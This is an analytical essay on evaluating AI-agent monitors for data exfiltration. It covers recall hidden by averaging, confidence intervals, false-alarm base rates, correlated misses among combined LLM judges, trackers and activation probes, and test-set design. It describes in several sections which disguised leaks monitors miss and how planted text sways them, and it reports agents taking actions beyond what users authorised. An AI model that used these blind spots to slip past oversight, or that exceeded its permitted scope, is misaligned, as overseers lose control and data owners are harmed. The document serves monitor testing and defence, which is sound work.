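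The tests also do not establish how well stored labels stop delayed leaks. Each series of requests ran within one continuous session, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks only weakly tested delayed effects. In the split tasks, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without the label checks and 0.2% with them. Planning before reading any outside text had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so few remained for the label checks to stop.

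A stored label also does not record how much a recipient already knows. The firm might let a broker have a customer's postcode on Monday and her date of birth on Thursday, though together they could identify her in a supposedly anonymous list of claims. To catch this, a monitor needs a history of what has left the firm as well as what the agent has read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one system, GAAP, that keeps such a history across tasks.

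## How a high overall recall can hide a missed class of attack

Every kind of monitor misses some class of leak, and an evaluation that combines all its test attempts into one recall figure can hide this. A monitor can miss nearly all the leaks in one class and still have high overall recall if the test contains few leaks of that class.

### Recall as a weighted average

Let wᵢ be the share of test attempts that belong to stratum i, and rᵢ the monitor's recall on that stratum. Overall recall is:

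R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

For example, the insurance firm might test a monitor on 900 plain attempts and 100 disguised ones. If the monitor flags 99% of the plain attempts and 20% of the disguised ones, it catches 891 + 20 = 911 of the 1,000, a recall of 91.1%. Other mixtures give very different results:

| Plain attempts | Disguised attempts | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
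| 90% | 10% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 27.9% |

The monitor is the same in every row. A tester could raise its recall by adding easy cases, so recall figures from two different tests are weak evidence of which monitor is better.

A recall of 20% on disguised attempts is realistic. The graph-based monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* caught 16 of 80 combined violations (20%) without its accumulated history. The complete monitor caught 69 of those 80 (86.2%) and 38 of 40 violations that did not depend on earlier steps (95.0%), for an overall recall of 89.2%. The same two rates would have given an overall recall of 92.1% if the test had contained 40 combined violations and 80 of the easier kind.

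Most published figures come without such a breakdown, but the formula limits how much they can hide. A stratum's recall is lowest when all the misses fall inside it, so:

rᵢ ≥ 1 − (1 − R) / wᵢ

Claude Code's classifier caught 94.3% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts and missed 57. If 100 of the attempts belonged to one difficult class, the classifier's recall on that class could be as low as 43%. If the class had 57 members or fewer, recall could be zero. Anthropic lists several types of attempt in the set, such as uploads to untrusted code repositories and passwords placed in web addresses. It reports only one miss rate for the whole set, so the misses could be spread across the types or concentrated in one.

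### Chest drains and harmful wording

Medical researchers have studied the same problem in software that reads X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures. It detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures, but these made up 38 of the 643 cases, so they barely affected the overall detection rate.

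Another model was built to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had one. The model ranked a random X-ray with the condition above one without it 94% of the time for patients with a drain and 77% of the time for those without. It did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were in most danger.

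Openly harmful wording could become a shortcut for an agent monitor, as chest drains can for a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. If most test attempts contain such wording, a monitor can score well by recognising it and still miss disguised leaks, which most need a monitor because nobody would notice them otherwise.

### Why test sets lean towards plain cases

Plain cases are easy to write because the author only has to state the harm. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, rely heavily on phrases such as "without getting caught", which real attackers rarely use. They also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items were nearly identical to another item. At a looser threshold for similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of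 school mathematics problems.

These collections test whether language models refuse harmful requests, so the percentages may not apply to tests of agent monitors. But anyone who writes test cases for a monitor can develop the same habit.

Plain cases are also easy to label. Anyone can see that a message sending every customer record to a private address is a leak. But to label the file of late accounts that the office agent sends to the collection agency, a person has to know when the agency's contract ended. For a disguised attempt, the labeller may have to read the whole session and know the firm's policies, so each case is slow to check and labellers are more likely to disagree.

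Developers can save time by asking a language model to write attacks, but this tends to produce easy ones. In *Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control*, 92% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 produced on request fell into the benchmark's easiest tier. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that the choice of method for generating attacks can make a monitor look much more reliable than it is.

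Adding real incidents to a test set doesn't fully correct this bias, because someone has to notice an incident before it can be included. Anthropic collected its 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A leak that nobody noticed would not be among them. The measured recall applies to the kinds of action people notice, and recall could be lower for the rest.

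Doctors call a related problem spectrum bias. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* explains that researchers often develop cancer tests on patients with advanced disease and on healthy people. These tests do worse in screening, which has to find early disease among people who may have other illnesses. A monitor evaluation has the same fault if it compares openly harmful attempts with completely routine work.

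### The same monitor on harder cases

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. On these tasks, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

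Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between the two figures to the workload and do not see a contradiction. They wrote their tasks to be ambiguous, so 81.0% is no better than the other figure as an estimate for ordinary use, but it does show how badly the monitor can do on one kind of case. It is also not a miss rate for leaks, because the tasks involved managing software systems.

Part of the failure came from actions the classifier never checked. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it did check. A recall figure that leaves out unchecked actions would describe the classifier's performance but overstate how well users are protected.

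The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of cases. It was 0.4% on ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff but 31.9% on the actions the classifier evaluated in the ambiguous tasks.

The recall of rule-based monitors also depends on how varied the attacks are. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) measured recall across eight LLM architectures, and measured the variety of attack patterns as entropy, in bits. Below 0.4 bits, where nearly all attacks follow one pattern, the monitors caught 50% to 75% of them. Above 2.5 bits, which is at least as varied as five equally common patterns, they caught 6% to 13%. Eight architectures are a small sample, but the correlation is strong, and one would expect it because each rule describes a particular pattern.

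An adversary who keeps trying can also concentrate on the attacks a monitor handles worst. In an experiment in *Red-Teaming Auto Mode* (Remedios, Storf and colleagues, 2026), production monitors failed to block over half of the attacks by a persistent adversarial agent.

### What a small stratum can establish

Reporting recall for each stratum would expose these differences, but it divides the test into smaller groups, and a perfect score on a small group is weak evidence. If a monitor's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence:

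m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases tested, with no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A monitor that catches all ten disguised leaks in a test could still miss about a quarter of such leaks in use. When a monitor misses none of the test cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

The usual error bars conceal this uncertainty. They take the observed rate p and add and subtract 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When a monitor misses nothing, p is zero and so is the width of the interval, which implies certainty after ten cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, whose limits are:

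[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

Auto mode missed nine of 52 real actions, or 17%. The 95% Wilson interval, which contains the true miss rates that would make this result unsurprising, is 9.4% to 29.7%. The classifier might therefore miss as few as one such action in eleven or as many as nearly one in three.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often different confidence intervals contain the true value. With 15 yes-or-no results, intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the test cases, contained it 69% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Wilson intervals contained it 96% of the time. On data from real evaluations, bootstrap intervals contained it 86% of the time.

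Small samples also make it hard to compare strata. The graph-based monitor's recall was 95.0% on the easier violations (Wilson interval 83% to 99%) and 86.2% on combined violations (77% to 92%). These intervals overlap enough that the gap could be due to chance, but the much lower recall of 20% without history could not be.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but test writers often produce many cases by varying a few. The 80 combined violations came from 16 templates. If a monitor caught all 80, the formula would give an upper limit of 3.7% on its miss rate. If variants of the same template always succeeded or failed together, the test would be equivalent to 16 independent cases, and the upper limit would be 17.1%.

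A large test set does not solve the problem if most of its cases are plain. In the insurance firm's test of 1,000 attempts, the 95% interval for overall recall is 89% to 93%. This narrow interval describes only the average for that mix of plain and disguised attempts, and does not show that the monitor misses four out of five disguised ones.

### Rare attempts and false alarms

Accurate recall figures for every stratum would still not show whether a monitor is usable, because real attempts are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows this for software that detects computer network break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is.

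Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day and affect ten records each, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an intrusion. Let b be this share, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is:

b·r / [ b·r + (1 − b)·f ]

Because so few records are intrusions, the false-alarm rate largely determines what share of alarms are real. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised false alarms on one in 1,000, only 2% would be.

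Agents pose the same problem. If one action in 100,000 is an attempt to leak data, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces about 400 false alarms for each attempt. Halving the false-alarm rate would cut that to 200, but raising recall from 94.3% to 100% would not change it. For half of all flags to be real attempts, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Whether 400 false alarms are too many depends on who deals with them. In Claude Code, the agent usually finds another approach after a denial, so most false alarms lead to a retry and need no human attention. In an office without such a system, a clerk might have to read 400 harmless messages for each attempted leak. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm system when half its alarms are false.

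Recall is therefore informative only when measured at a false-alarm rate that the people involved can handle. Suppose that each day the office agent takes 20,000 actions and a clerk can check ten flags. The monitor's threshold then has to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.05%, an eighth of auto mode's rate, and the firm needs to know the monitor's recall at that threshold.

A stricter limit on false alarms will probably reduce recall most for disguised attempts, since they look most like ordinary work. Overall recall can hide this loss too. If recall fell from 99% to 98% on plain attempts and from 20% to 5% on disguised ones, overall recall on the firm's test would fall only from 91.1% to 88.7%.

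Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. By the formula for perfect scores, a firm would need about 6,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.05%, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 0.001%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, doesn't show how well a monitor catches rare attacks. If one action in 100,000 were an exfiltration attempt, a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct about 99.999% of the time. For the same reason, it means little that nearly every action a monitor allows is harmless.

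Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how rare serious events can be. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for cases where its models had broken into real outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

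Anthropic already knew of all four incidents, so the search found nothing new of similar severity. The search's recall is still unknown, because nobody knows how many incidents there were to find. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of the four. It missed the fourth because it overlooked a group of transcripts in which the models also had internet access.

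## Whether combining different kinds of monitor closes the gap

A firm that knows its monitor misses one class of leak can add another monitor and flag an action if either one detects a problem. A leak then gets through only if every monitor misses it, which is a joint miss. The frequency of joint misses depends on whether the monitors tend to miss the same attempts. Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago, when they began to run backup programs.

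### Why separately built programs fail together

Suppose a nuclear plant runs two separately written emergency shutdown programs, either of which can shut down the reactor. If each fails in one emergency out of 1,000, both fail together in one out of a million only if their failures are independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the evidence against assuming independence. In one of the best-known experiments, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Groups of three versions that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, but some groups did worse than some single versions.

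*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others for every programmer, so one program's failure on an input is a sign that the input is hard and that other programs will fail on it too, even if the teams never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately built programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard.

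Their model assumes that every team works in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. The same mathematics applies to monitors. Let a(x) be the chance that monitor A misses attack x, and b(x) the chance that monitor B misses it. If chance alone decides each verdict on a given attack, both miss it with probability a(x)·b(x). Averaging over all attacks gives:

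joint-miss rate = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + cov(a, b)

The covariance, cov(a, b), is positive if the attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It is zero if all attacks are equally hard for B, and negative if B is best at catching the attacks A usually misses. With a negative covariance, the combination does better than it would if the monitors' misses were independent.

### The insurance firm's second monitor

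The insurance firm's monitor misses 1% of the 900 plain attempts in its test and 80% of the 100 disguised ones, or 8.9% overall. The firm could add a second monitor with the same strengths and weaknesses, such as another LLM judge that reads the same transcript. If the two monitors' misses were independent, both would miss 0.089 × 0.089, or 0.8%, of attempts. The covariance between their misses adds 5.6 percentage points, so both would actually miss 6.4%.

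The firm could instead add a weaker monitor of another family that misses 20% of both disguised and undisguised attempts. Alone, it would let through 200 attempts, more than twice as many as the original. But because it misses both classes at the same rate, the covariance between the two monitors' misses is zero, and the pair misses only 1.8% of attempts.

| The original monitor's partner | Plain attempts both miss (of 900) | Disguised attempts both miss (of 100) | Joint-miss rate | Rate that independence predicts |
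|---|---|---|---|---|
| A similar monitor | 0.1 | 64 | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Misses 20% of both classes | 1.8 | 16 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Misses 30% of plain and 10% of disguised attempts | 2.7 | 8 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

The partner in the last row misses 28% of all attempts, the most of the three, but its pairing has the fewest attempts that both monitors miss. A tester who ranked monitors by overall recall would choose the similar monitor, even though that pairing has the most.

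Littlewood and colleagues warn that if a very different method produces unreliable enough programs, two programs built by the better method will work better together than one built by each. In the firm's case, a monitor that missed both classes equally often would be a worse partner than the similar one only if it missed more than 72% of attempts.

These figures assume that the monitors' misses are independent within each class, so among disguised attempts, a miss by one monitor does not make a miss by the other more likely. Littlewood and colleagues expect such assumptions to be too optimistic, because cases within a class also vary in difficulty. If the two similar monitors missed exactly the same attempts, the rate would stay at 8.9%. At best it would be 6.0%, because two monitors that each miss 80 of 100 disguised attempts must share at least 60 of those misses. With the partner that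 misses 20% of both classes, the rate would be between 0% and 2.9%, which is lower than the best case for two similar monitors.

### What a second monitor costs in false alarms

When either monitor can raise a flag, their false alarms add up, minus any they share:

combined false-alarm rate = A's rate + B's rate − share of harmless actions that both flag

Two monitors that each flag 0.4% of harmless actions will together flag between 0.4% and 0.8%. Similar monitors probably share many false alarms, so adding a similar monitor creates fewer new ones but also catches less exfiltration. Monitors that use different evidence are likely to come close to 0.8%. For an office agent that takes 20,000 actions a day, that rate means about 160 false alarms a day, compared with 80 from one monitor.

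A firm with a fixed limit on false alarms has to divide it between its monitors. If a clerk can check only ten flags a day, two monitors with no false alarms in common can raise about five each. Both then need stricter thresholds, which lower their recall. The firm would get the 1.8% joint-miss rate only if both monitors kept their recall at those thresholds. A fair test compares the pair with the best single monitor at the same total number of false alarms.

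The firm could also require both monitors to object before it blocks an action. This reduces false alarms, but a leak gets through if either monitor misses it. The original monitor and the partner that misses 20% would together miss 27.1% of attempts. Claude Code's classifier works this way, since its second stage reviews only what the first has flagged. So did the LLM judge that Cai and colleagues added to their data-flow tracker. Such a judge is useful when the tracker flags too much, but it cannot catch a leak that the tracker missed.

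### Errors that language models share

Two LLM judges from different companies may still miss the same things, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models. One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

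Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

This measure does not carry over directly to monitors. Two monitors that miss a leak have necessarily given the same wrong answer, "allow", so the useful figure is how often their misses coincide. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that does capture this, called error consistency:

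k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if the models had the same individual accuracies but their errors were independent. On the firm's test, the two similar monitors agree on 95.0% of attempts and would be expected to agree on 83.8% if their errors were independent, so k is 0.69. For the original monitor and the partner that misses 20% of both classes, k is zero.

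Goel and colleagues extended the measure to questions with several options and to models' stated probabilities. They found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If monitors follow the same trend, two new LLM judges would each miss fewer cases than the two old ones they replaced, but a larger fraction of the remaining misses would be cases that both judges miss.

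Similarity between the monitor and the agent may also matter. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers and found that, even after adjusting for accuracy, each judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. An LLM monitor might similarly accept a mistaken action that it would have taken itself. But the tests used exam questions, so they are only weak evidence of how monitors would judge agents' actions.

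### Mixing lineages on the same code

An LLM monitor's lineage is the pretrained base model it descends from. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested whether monitors of different lineages complement each other. The monitors had to find backdoored programs, which pass the visible tests but fail on a hidden input. The main test had 172 backdoored programs and 1,203 honest ones.

Jha compared 24 open-weight models from nine lineages as monitors, scoring each on how well it ranked backdoored programs above honest ones while keeping its false-alarm rate at or below 10%. Scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.803, where a perfect monitor would score 1 and a random one 0.05.

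Mixing lineages did not improve detection. When Jha replaced a monitor's partner with one of similar skill from another lineage, the pair's score fell by 0.008, which is within the range of chance. Jha also chose panels on one set of attacks and tested them on another, varying how much the choice favoured monitors that disagreed with each other:

| Monitors chosen | Score on the new attacks |
|---|---|
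| The single most skilled monitor | 0.733 |
| Three monitors, chosen for skill alone | 0.723 |
| Three monitors, chosen for skill with a heavy weight on disagreement | 0.440 |
| Three monitors, chosen for disagreement alone | 0.068 |

Disagreement between monitors is a poor guide to which ones to combine, because weak monitors disagree with other monitors by making different mistakes. More skilled monitors agreed more because they found the same real backdoors. Jha split agreement into two parts, one due to how easy each backdoor is to detect and the other due to shared errors. These parts had opposite relationships with a panel's gain over its best member, so total agreement barely predicted that gain. Choosing panels by the shared-error part alone did not help either.

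These results are consistent with the joint-miss formula, which includes both monitors' miss rates as well as the covariance of their misses. A monitor that guesses at random has no covariance with any other, but it catches almost nothing at a strict false-alarm limit.

Jha's panels averaged their members' scores, so a weak monitor's low score could offset a strong monitor's justifiably high one. A panel that flagged whatever any member flagged would avoid this problem but raise more false alarms. The experiment is therefore better evidence against averaging in weak monitors than against letting a second monitor block actions on its own.

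*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (Koran, Yun and colleagues, 2026) did find gains from variety. Its best trio of different monitors, all built on GPT-4.1-mini, improved detection 2.4 times as much as three identical ones. The disagreement arises partly because Jha compares a panel with its own best member, a harder standard than an ordinary monitor. In a side test with six differently worded prompts for one model, the best panel scored 0.226, which was 52% above the standard prompt's 0.149 but slightly below the best single prompt's 0.228.

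Jha's finding about lineage is less certain than the finding about skill. With 22 monitors, pairs from the same lineage agreed significantly more than pairs from different lineages. Adding two more monitors reduced that difference by over a third and made it no longer significant. The test could also have missed small benefits. No monitor had more than 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the larger models that companies use.

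### Giving monitors different records

All of Jha's monitors read the same code. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) varied what monitors read. An agent proposes to pay a supplier, and each monitor compares the payment with one of three records: the invoice e-mail, the company's own vendor record or the supplier's web portal. Any one of these is enough to expose a wrong account or amount. Pairing each of four small models with each record gives twelve monitors. All twelve also read the agent's note justifying the payment.

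The attacks tried either to get a fraud approved or to get a correct payment blocked. In 99.9% of 3,120 fraud tests, any monitors that wrongly approved the payment had all read the same record. This is partly due to the design, because a forged invoice reaches only the monitors that read the invoice. The justification, however, reached all twelve monitors, so a persuasive one could have fooled readers of every record, but none did so reliably. The most successful justification got its target to approve 8.3% of the frauds used to develop it.

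Monitors that shared a record tended to fail together under attack (rank correlation 0.70). Shared lineage (0.01) and shared errors on payments that nobody had attacked (−0.11) predicted almost nothing. The last result is a reason for caution about Kim and colleagues' findings, since errors on ordinary questions may not show which monitors an attack will fool together.

Blocking followed a different pattern. Planted text persuaded the more gullible models to refuse correct payments whichever record they read. Zanolini therefore compared rules that count approving monitors with one that counts records, which approves a payment if the approving monitors have read at least two of the three:

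| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals must cover at least two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Best vote count, weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |

A simple majority vote blocked 57.1% of correct payments. Requiring approval from two model families instead of two records let through 31.1% of frauds, because a forged record could fool several families at once.

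Zanolini had also set a worst-case test in advance, to check whether any rule for combining the twelve monitors' verdicts could handle every measured attack. The monitors failed it. One attack caused ten of them to block correct payments, and the two that still approved had both read the invoice. A forged invoice could produce the same two approvals for a fraud, so no rule could approve the correct payment and also block the fraud.

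Adding a rule engine solved this. The engine compares the payment's fields with the vendor record, and planted text does not affect it. Together, its approval and those of the two invoice readers covered two records, and the enlarged group passed the test on every measured attack. The rule that counts records then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count.

Stronger models resisted persuasion, but even they cannot detect a forgery from a record that looks genuine. When Zanolini replayed the attacks on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the models ignored the planted text in all but one case. But across all 2,040 verdicts by Opus and Astra, the monitor was wrong every time someone had altered the record it read and right every other time.

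### How much the difference in evidence explains

Differences in what the monitors read explain part of the contrast between these studies. Monitors that read the same material can all miss whatever is hard to see in it. Xu's ceiling on recall makes this precise for transcripts. The ceiling also applies to a combination of monitors that read the same transcript, because the combination is itself a monitor reading that transcript. Only further evidence, such as a contract register or a second run, can raise the ceiling.

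But the two studies are not a controlled comparison, because they differ in task, models, combination rule and measure of success. The input to Jha's monitors also included the backdoor, so when they missed it, they had failed to recognise evidence they already had. In such cases a more skilled monitor can help without any new evidence, which fits Jha's results.

Zanolini's experiment is more direct evidence because it varied the model and the record separately. Even there, differences in what the monitors read do not explain all of the results. The rule engine read the same vendor record as four of the other monitors, but it added a method that planted text could not influence, so a different method can be valuable even when monitors read the same record.

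Neither study tested exfiltration, and the rule that counts records may not work for it. Any single payment record could expose the fraud, but a disguised leak may show up in only one place. When the office agent sends the file of late accounts to the former collection agency, the message looks ordinary to an LLM judge, and the data-flow tracker uses an outdated label that still permits the transfer. Only a monitor that checks the contract register has evidence of a leak. A rule that required approval from only two of the three monitors would let the file go.

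The firm would have to let the register check block the message on its own. When any single monitor can block a message, each added monitor brings its own false alarms. Looking up a contract's end date should produce few, while a tracker that treats every file the agent has read as a possible source would produce many.

Sources that look separate can also share an origin. Zanolini counts records that draw on the same upstream feed as a single source. If the firm's list of approved addresses, its tracker's labels and its LLM judge's list of trusted partners all came from one contact database, an outdated entry there would make all three wrong.

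Jha and Zanolini did not measure how often an LLM judge and a data-flow tracker miss the same leak, which a firm would need to know before combining them. The two may share fewer misses than two judges would, because a judge tends to miss leaks that sound harmless, while a tracker relies on labels that follow a file regardless of how a message sounds. Both could still miss a leak that involves an unlabelled source or an outdated permission.

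### Activation probes

Activation probes use another kind of evidence, the activity inside the agent's neural network. As the model processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on examples of them. It runs alongside the agent and adds little overhead. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that capturing the activations caused no detectable delay for a single request. But a probe needs access to the network's internals, so an insurance firm that rents its model would have to rely on the provider to run one.

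Gao tested whether probes work as alarms. In three tests, Gao compared a monitor that used only text with one that combined text and activations, after setting each threshold on separate data to keep false alarms below 5%:

| Task | Caught using text alone | Caught using text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise high-stakes requests | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Predict that a model will refuse a request | 61.3% | 71.9% |
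| Predict that an agent will carry out a planted instruction | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |

The probe helped most in the test on high-stakes requests, where the text monitor was simplest and used only features of the wording. In the other two tests, the text monitor also used a language model's forecasts. The probe added nothing in the test with planted instructions, which is the closest of the three to an agent leaking data.

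A probe's ranking score can also greatly overstate how well it catches harmful runs. Another version in the test of planted instructions ranked a harmful run above a harmless one 92% of the time, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases. The 92% figure averages over all possible thresholds, including many that produce far more false alarms than a firm could accept.

Thresholds did not carry over reliably either. In the same test, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced false alarm rates of 18.7% for the main probe and 20.0% for both the combined monitor and the text monitor, so the problem was not specific to probes. The harmless cases in the final test differed from those Gao had used to set the thresholds.

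Any monitor that runs at each step is more likely to raise a false alarm on a task with more steps. If checks are independent, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks with ten checks and 64% of those with twenty. Gao therefore counted false alarms per task instead of per check, and counted a task as a false alarm if any of ten attempts at it raised one.

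Counting by task also leaves less independent data. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, a tester needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks. In a fourth test, on an agent that operates business software through a web browser, Gao had only 23 such tasks and so set no threshold.

It is also unclear how much new evidence a probe provides. An agent's input and network fully determine its activations, so in theory a monitor that read the same input and could reproduce the network would do at least as well as any probe.

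Real monitors often have less information. Claude Code's classifier, for example, does not receive tool outputs, but the agent's activations reflect them. A probe on those activations might therefore detect that the agent was drawing on a customer's medical record when the classifier could see only the outgoing message. Gao did not test this pairing, and it would lose some of the protection that Anthropic gains by withholding tool outputs, because text planted in them could influence the probe through the agent's activations.

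## What a monitor evaluation should include

The insurance firm needs a test whose correct answers it knows to find out which leaks its monitors miss, alone or together. It must also include the difficult leaks in the test and report their results separately from those for the easy ones.

### Classes based on missing evidence

The firm could sort its test leaks by the kind of data involved, such as passwords or medical records. That would not explain a monitor's misses, because the same monitor can catch one leak of a diagnosis and miss another. It is more useful to sort leaks by the fact that a monitor would need in order to recognise them but doesn't receive. For a monitor that reads the actions of a single session, the office agent's leaks could fall into five classes:

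| Class | Example | What the monitor lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The agent e-mails every customer record to a private address | Nothing |
| Hidden source | The agent rewords a diagnosis that it read several steps earlier | Where the sentence came from |
| Expired permission | The agent sends the late accounts to the former collection agency | The contract's end date |
| Earlier session | The agent writes to a broker from notes it saved on Monday | Monday's session |
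| Hidden influence | The agent offers a different hour because of a confidential interview | What it would have offered otherwise |

The list depends on the monitor. A data-flow tracker records where a sentence came from, so it should handle the second class fairly easily, but it has no more information about the contract than an LLM judge does.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors and found large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. The models missed openly unsafe behaviour least often. They missed far more cases in which a hint in the prompt had swayed an answer, though they raised few false alarms on that kind of case. The benchmark's 3,010 cases cover question answering, code and reasoning, so the results do not measure how well monitors catch leaks by agents.

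Instructing the monitor to quote evidence for each accusation reduced misses on openly unsafe behaviour but sharply increased false alarms. It helped little with swayed answers, perhaps because no single passage contains the evidence.

Every class should include leaks that no attacker caused, since these contain no hostile text for a monitor to find. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 office tasks of this kind built by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. In one, a pushy customer with a delayed order asks a support agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. The institutes tested agents without a separate monitor, but their tasks would also suit a test of monitors.

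### Matched cases

If the plain leaks in a test involve passwords and the disguised ones involve postal addresses, a difference in recall could be due to the data rather than the disguise. The firm can avoid this by writing each leak in two versions, with the same data and recipient. In the plain version, the agent sends the collection agency a diagnosis in a message headed "confidential medical details". In the disguised version, it rewords the diagnosis and includes it in a routine account update.

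Matched pairs also make a small test more informative. Suppose a monitor gives different verdicts on the two versions in 12 pairs, and in all 12 it caught the plain version and missed the disguised one. If disguise made no difference, the monitor would be equally likely to miss either version in each of these pairs, and it would miss the same version in all 12 only about once in 2,000 such tests.

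The evaluation should also pair each disguised leak with a harmless version that is as similar to it as possible. For the accounts sent after the contract ended, the harmless version is the same file sent to the same address a week before the end date. For the diagnosis, it is the account update without the medical sentence. If a monitor flags both versions in a pair, something other than the leak triggered it.

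One of the Korean tasks is a good model for such twins. An agent passes a customer's details to two partner companies. The company that registers contracts must receive the payment status but not the customer's name or address, while the company that makes deliveries must receive the name and address but not the payment status. Each fact is required in one message and forbidden in the other, so a monitor cannot succeed merely by recognising sensitive data.

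Yang and colleagues paired all 1,505 of their harmful cases with harmless ones. They included a case of a hint swaying a model's answer only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint and wrongly with it, which ruled out ordinary mistakes. They included a case of a model exploiting a loophole in its task only if two experts agreed that it had.

The harmless cases showed the usual tradeoff, in which models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54 across the 22 models). A small model that the team trained on swayed answers missed few cases in almost every class, so a test without harmless cases would have ranked it near the top, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless cases.

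Look-alikes cannot show how many false alarms a clerk will face each day, so the firm also needs to test the monitor on a large sample of ordinary actions and report those results in a separate row.

### Classes that the monitor's builder has not seen

Developers usually tune a monitor on some cases and test it on others. If they split the cases at random, variants of the same leak end up in both sets, and the test measures how well the monitor handles familiar leaks. A firm should instead withhold at least one whole class of leak from whoever writes the monitor's rules, prompts or training data.

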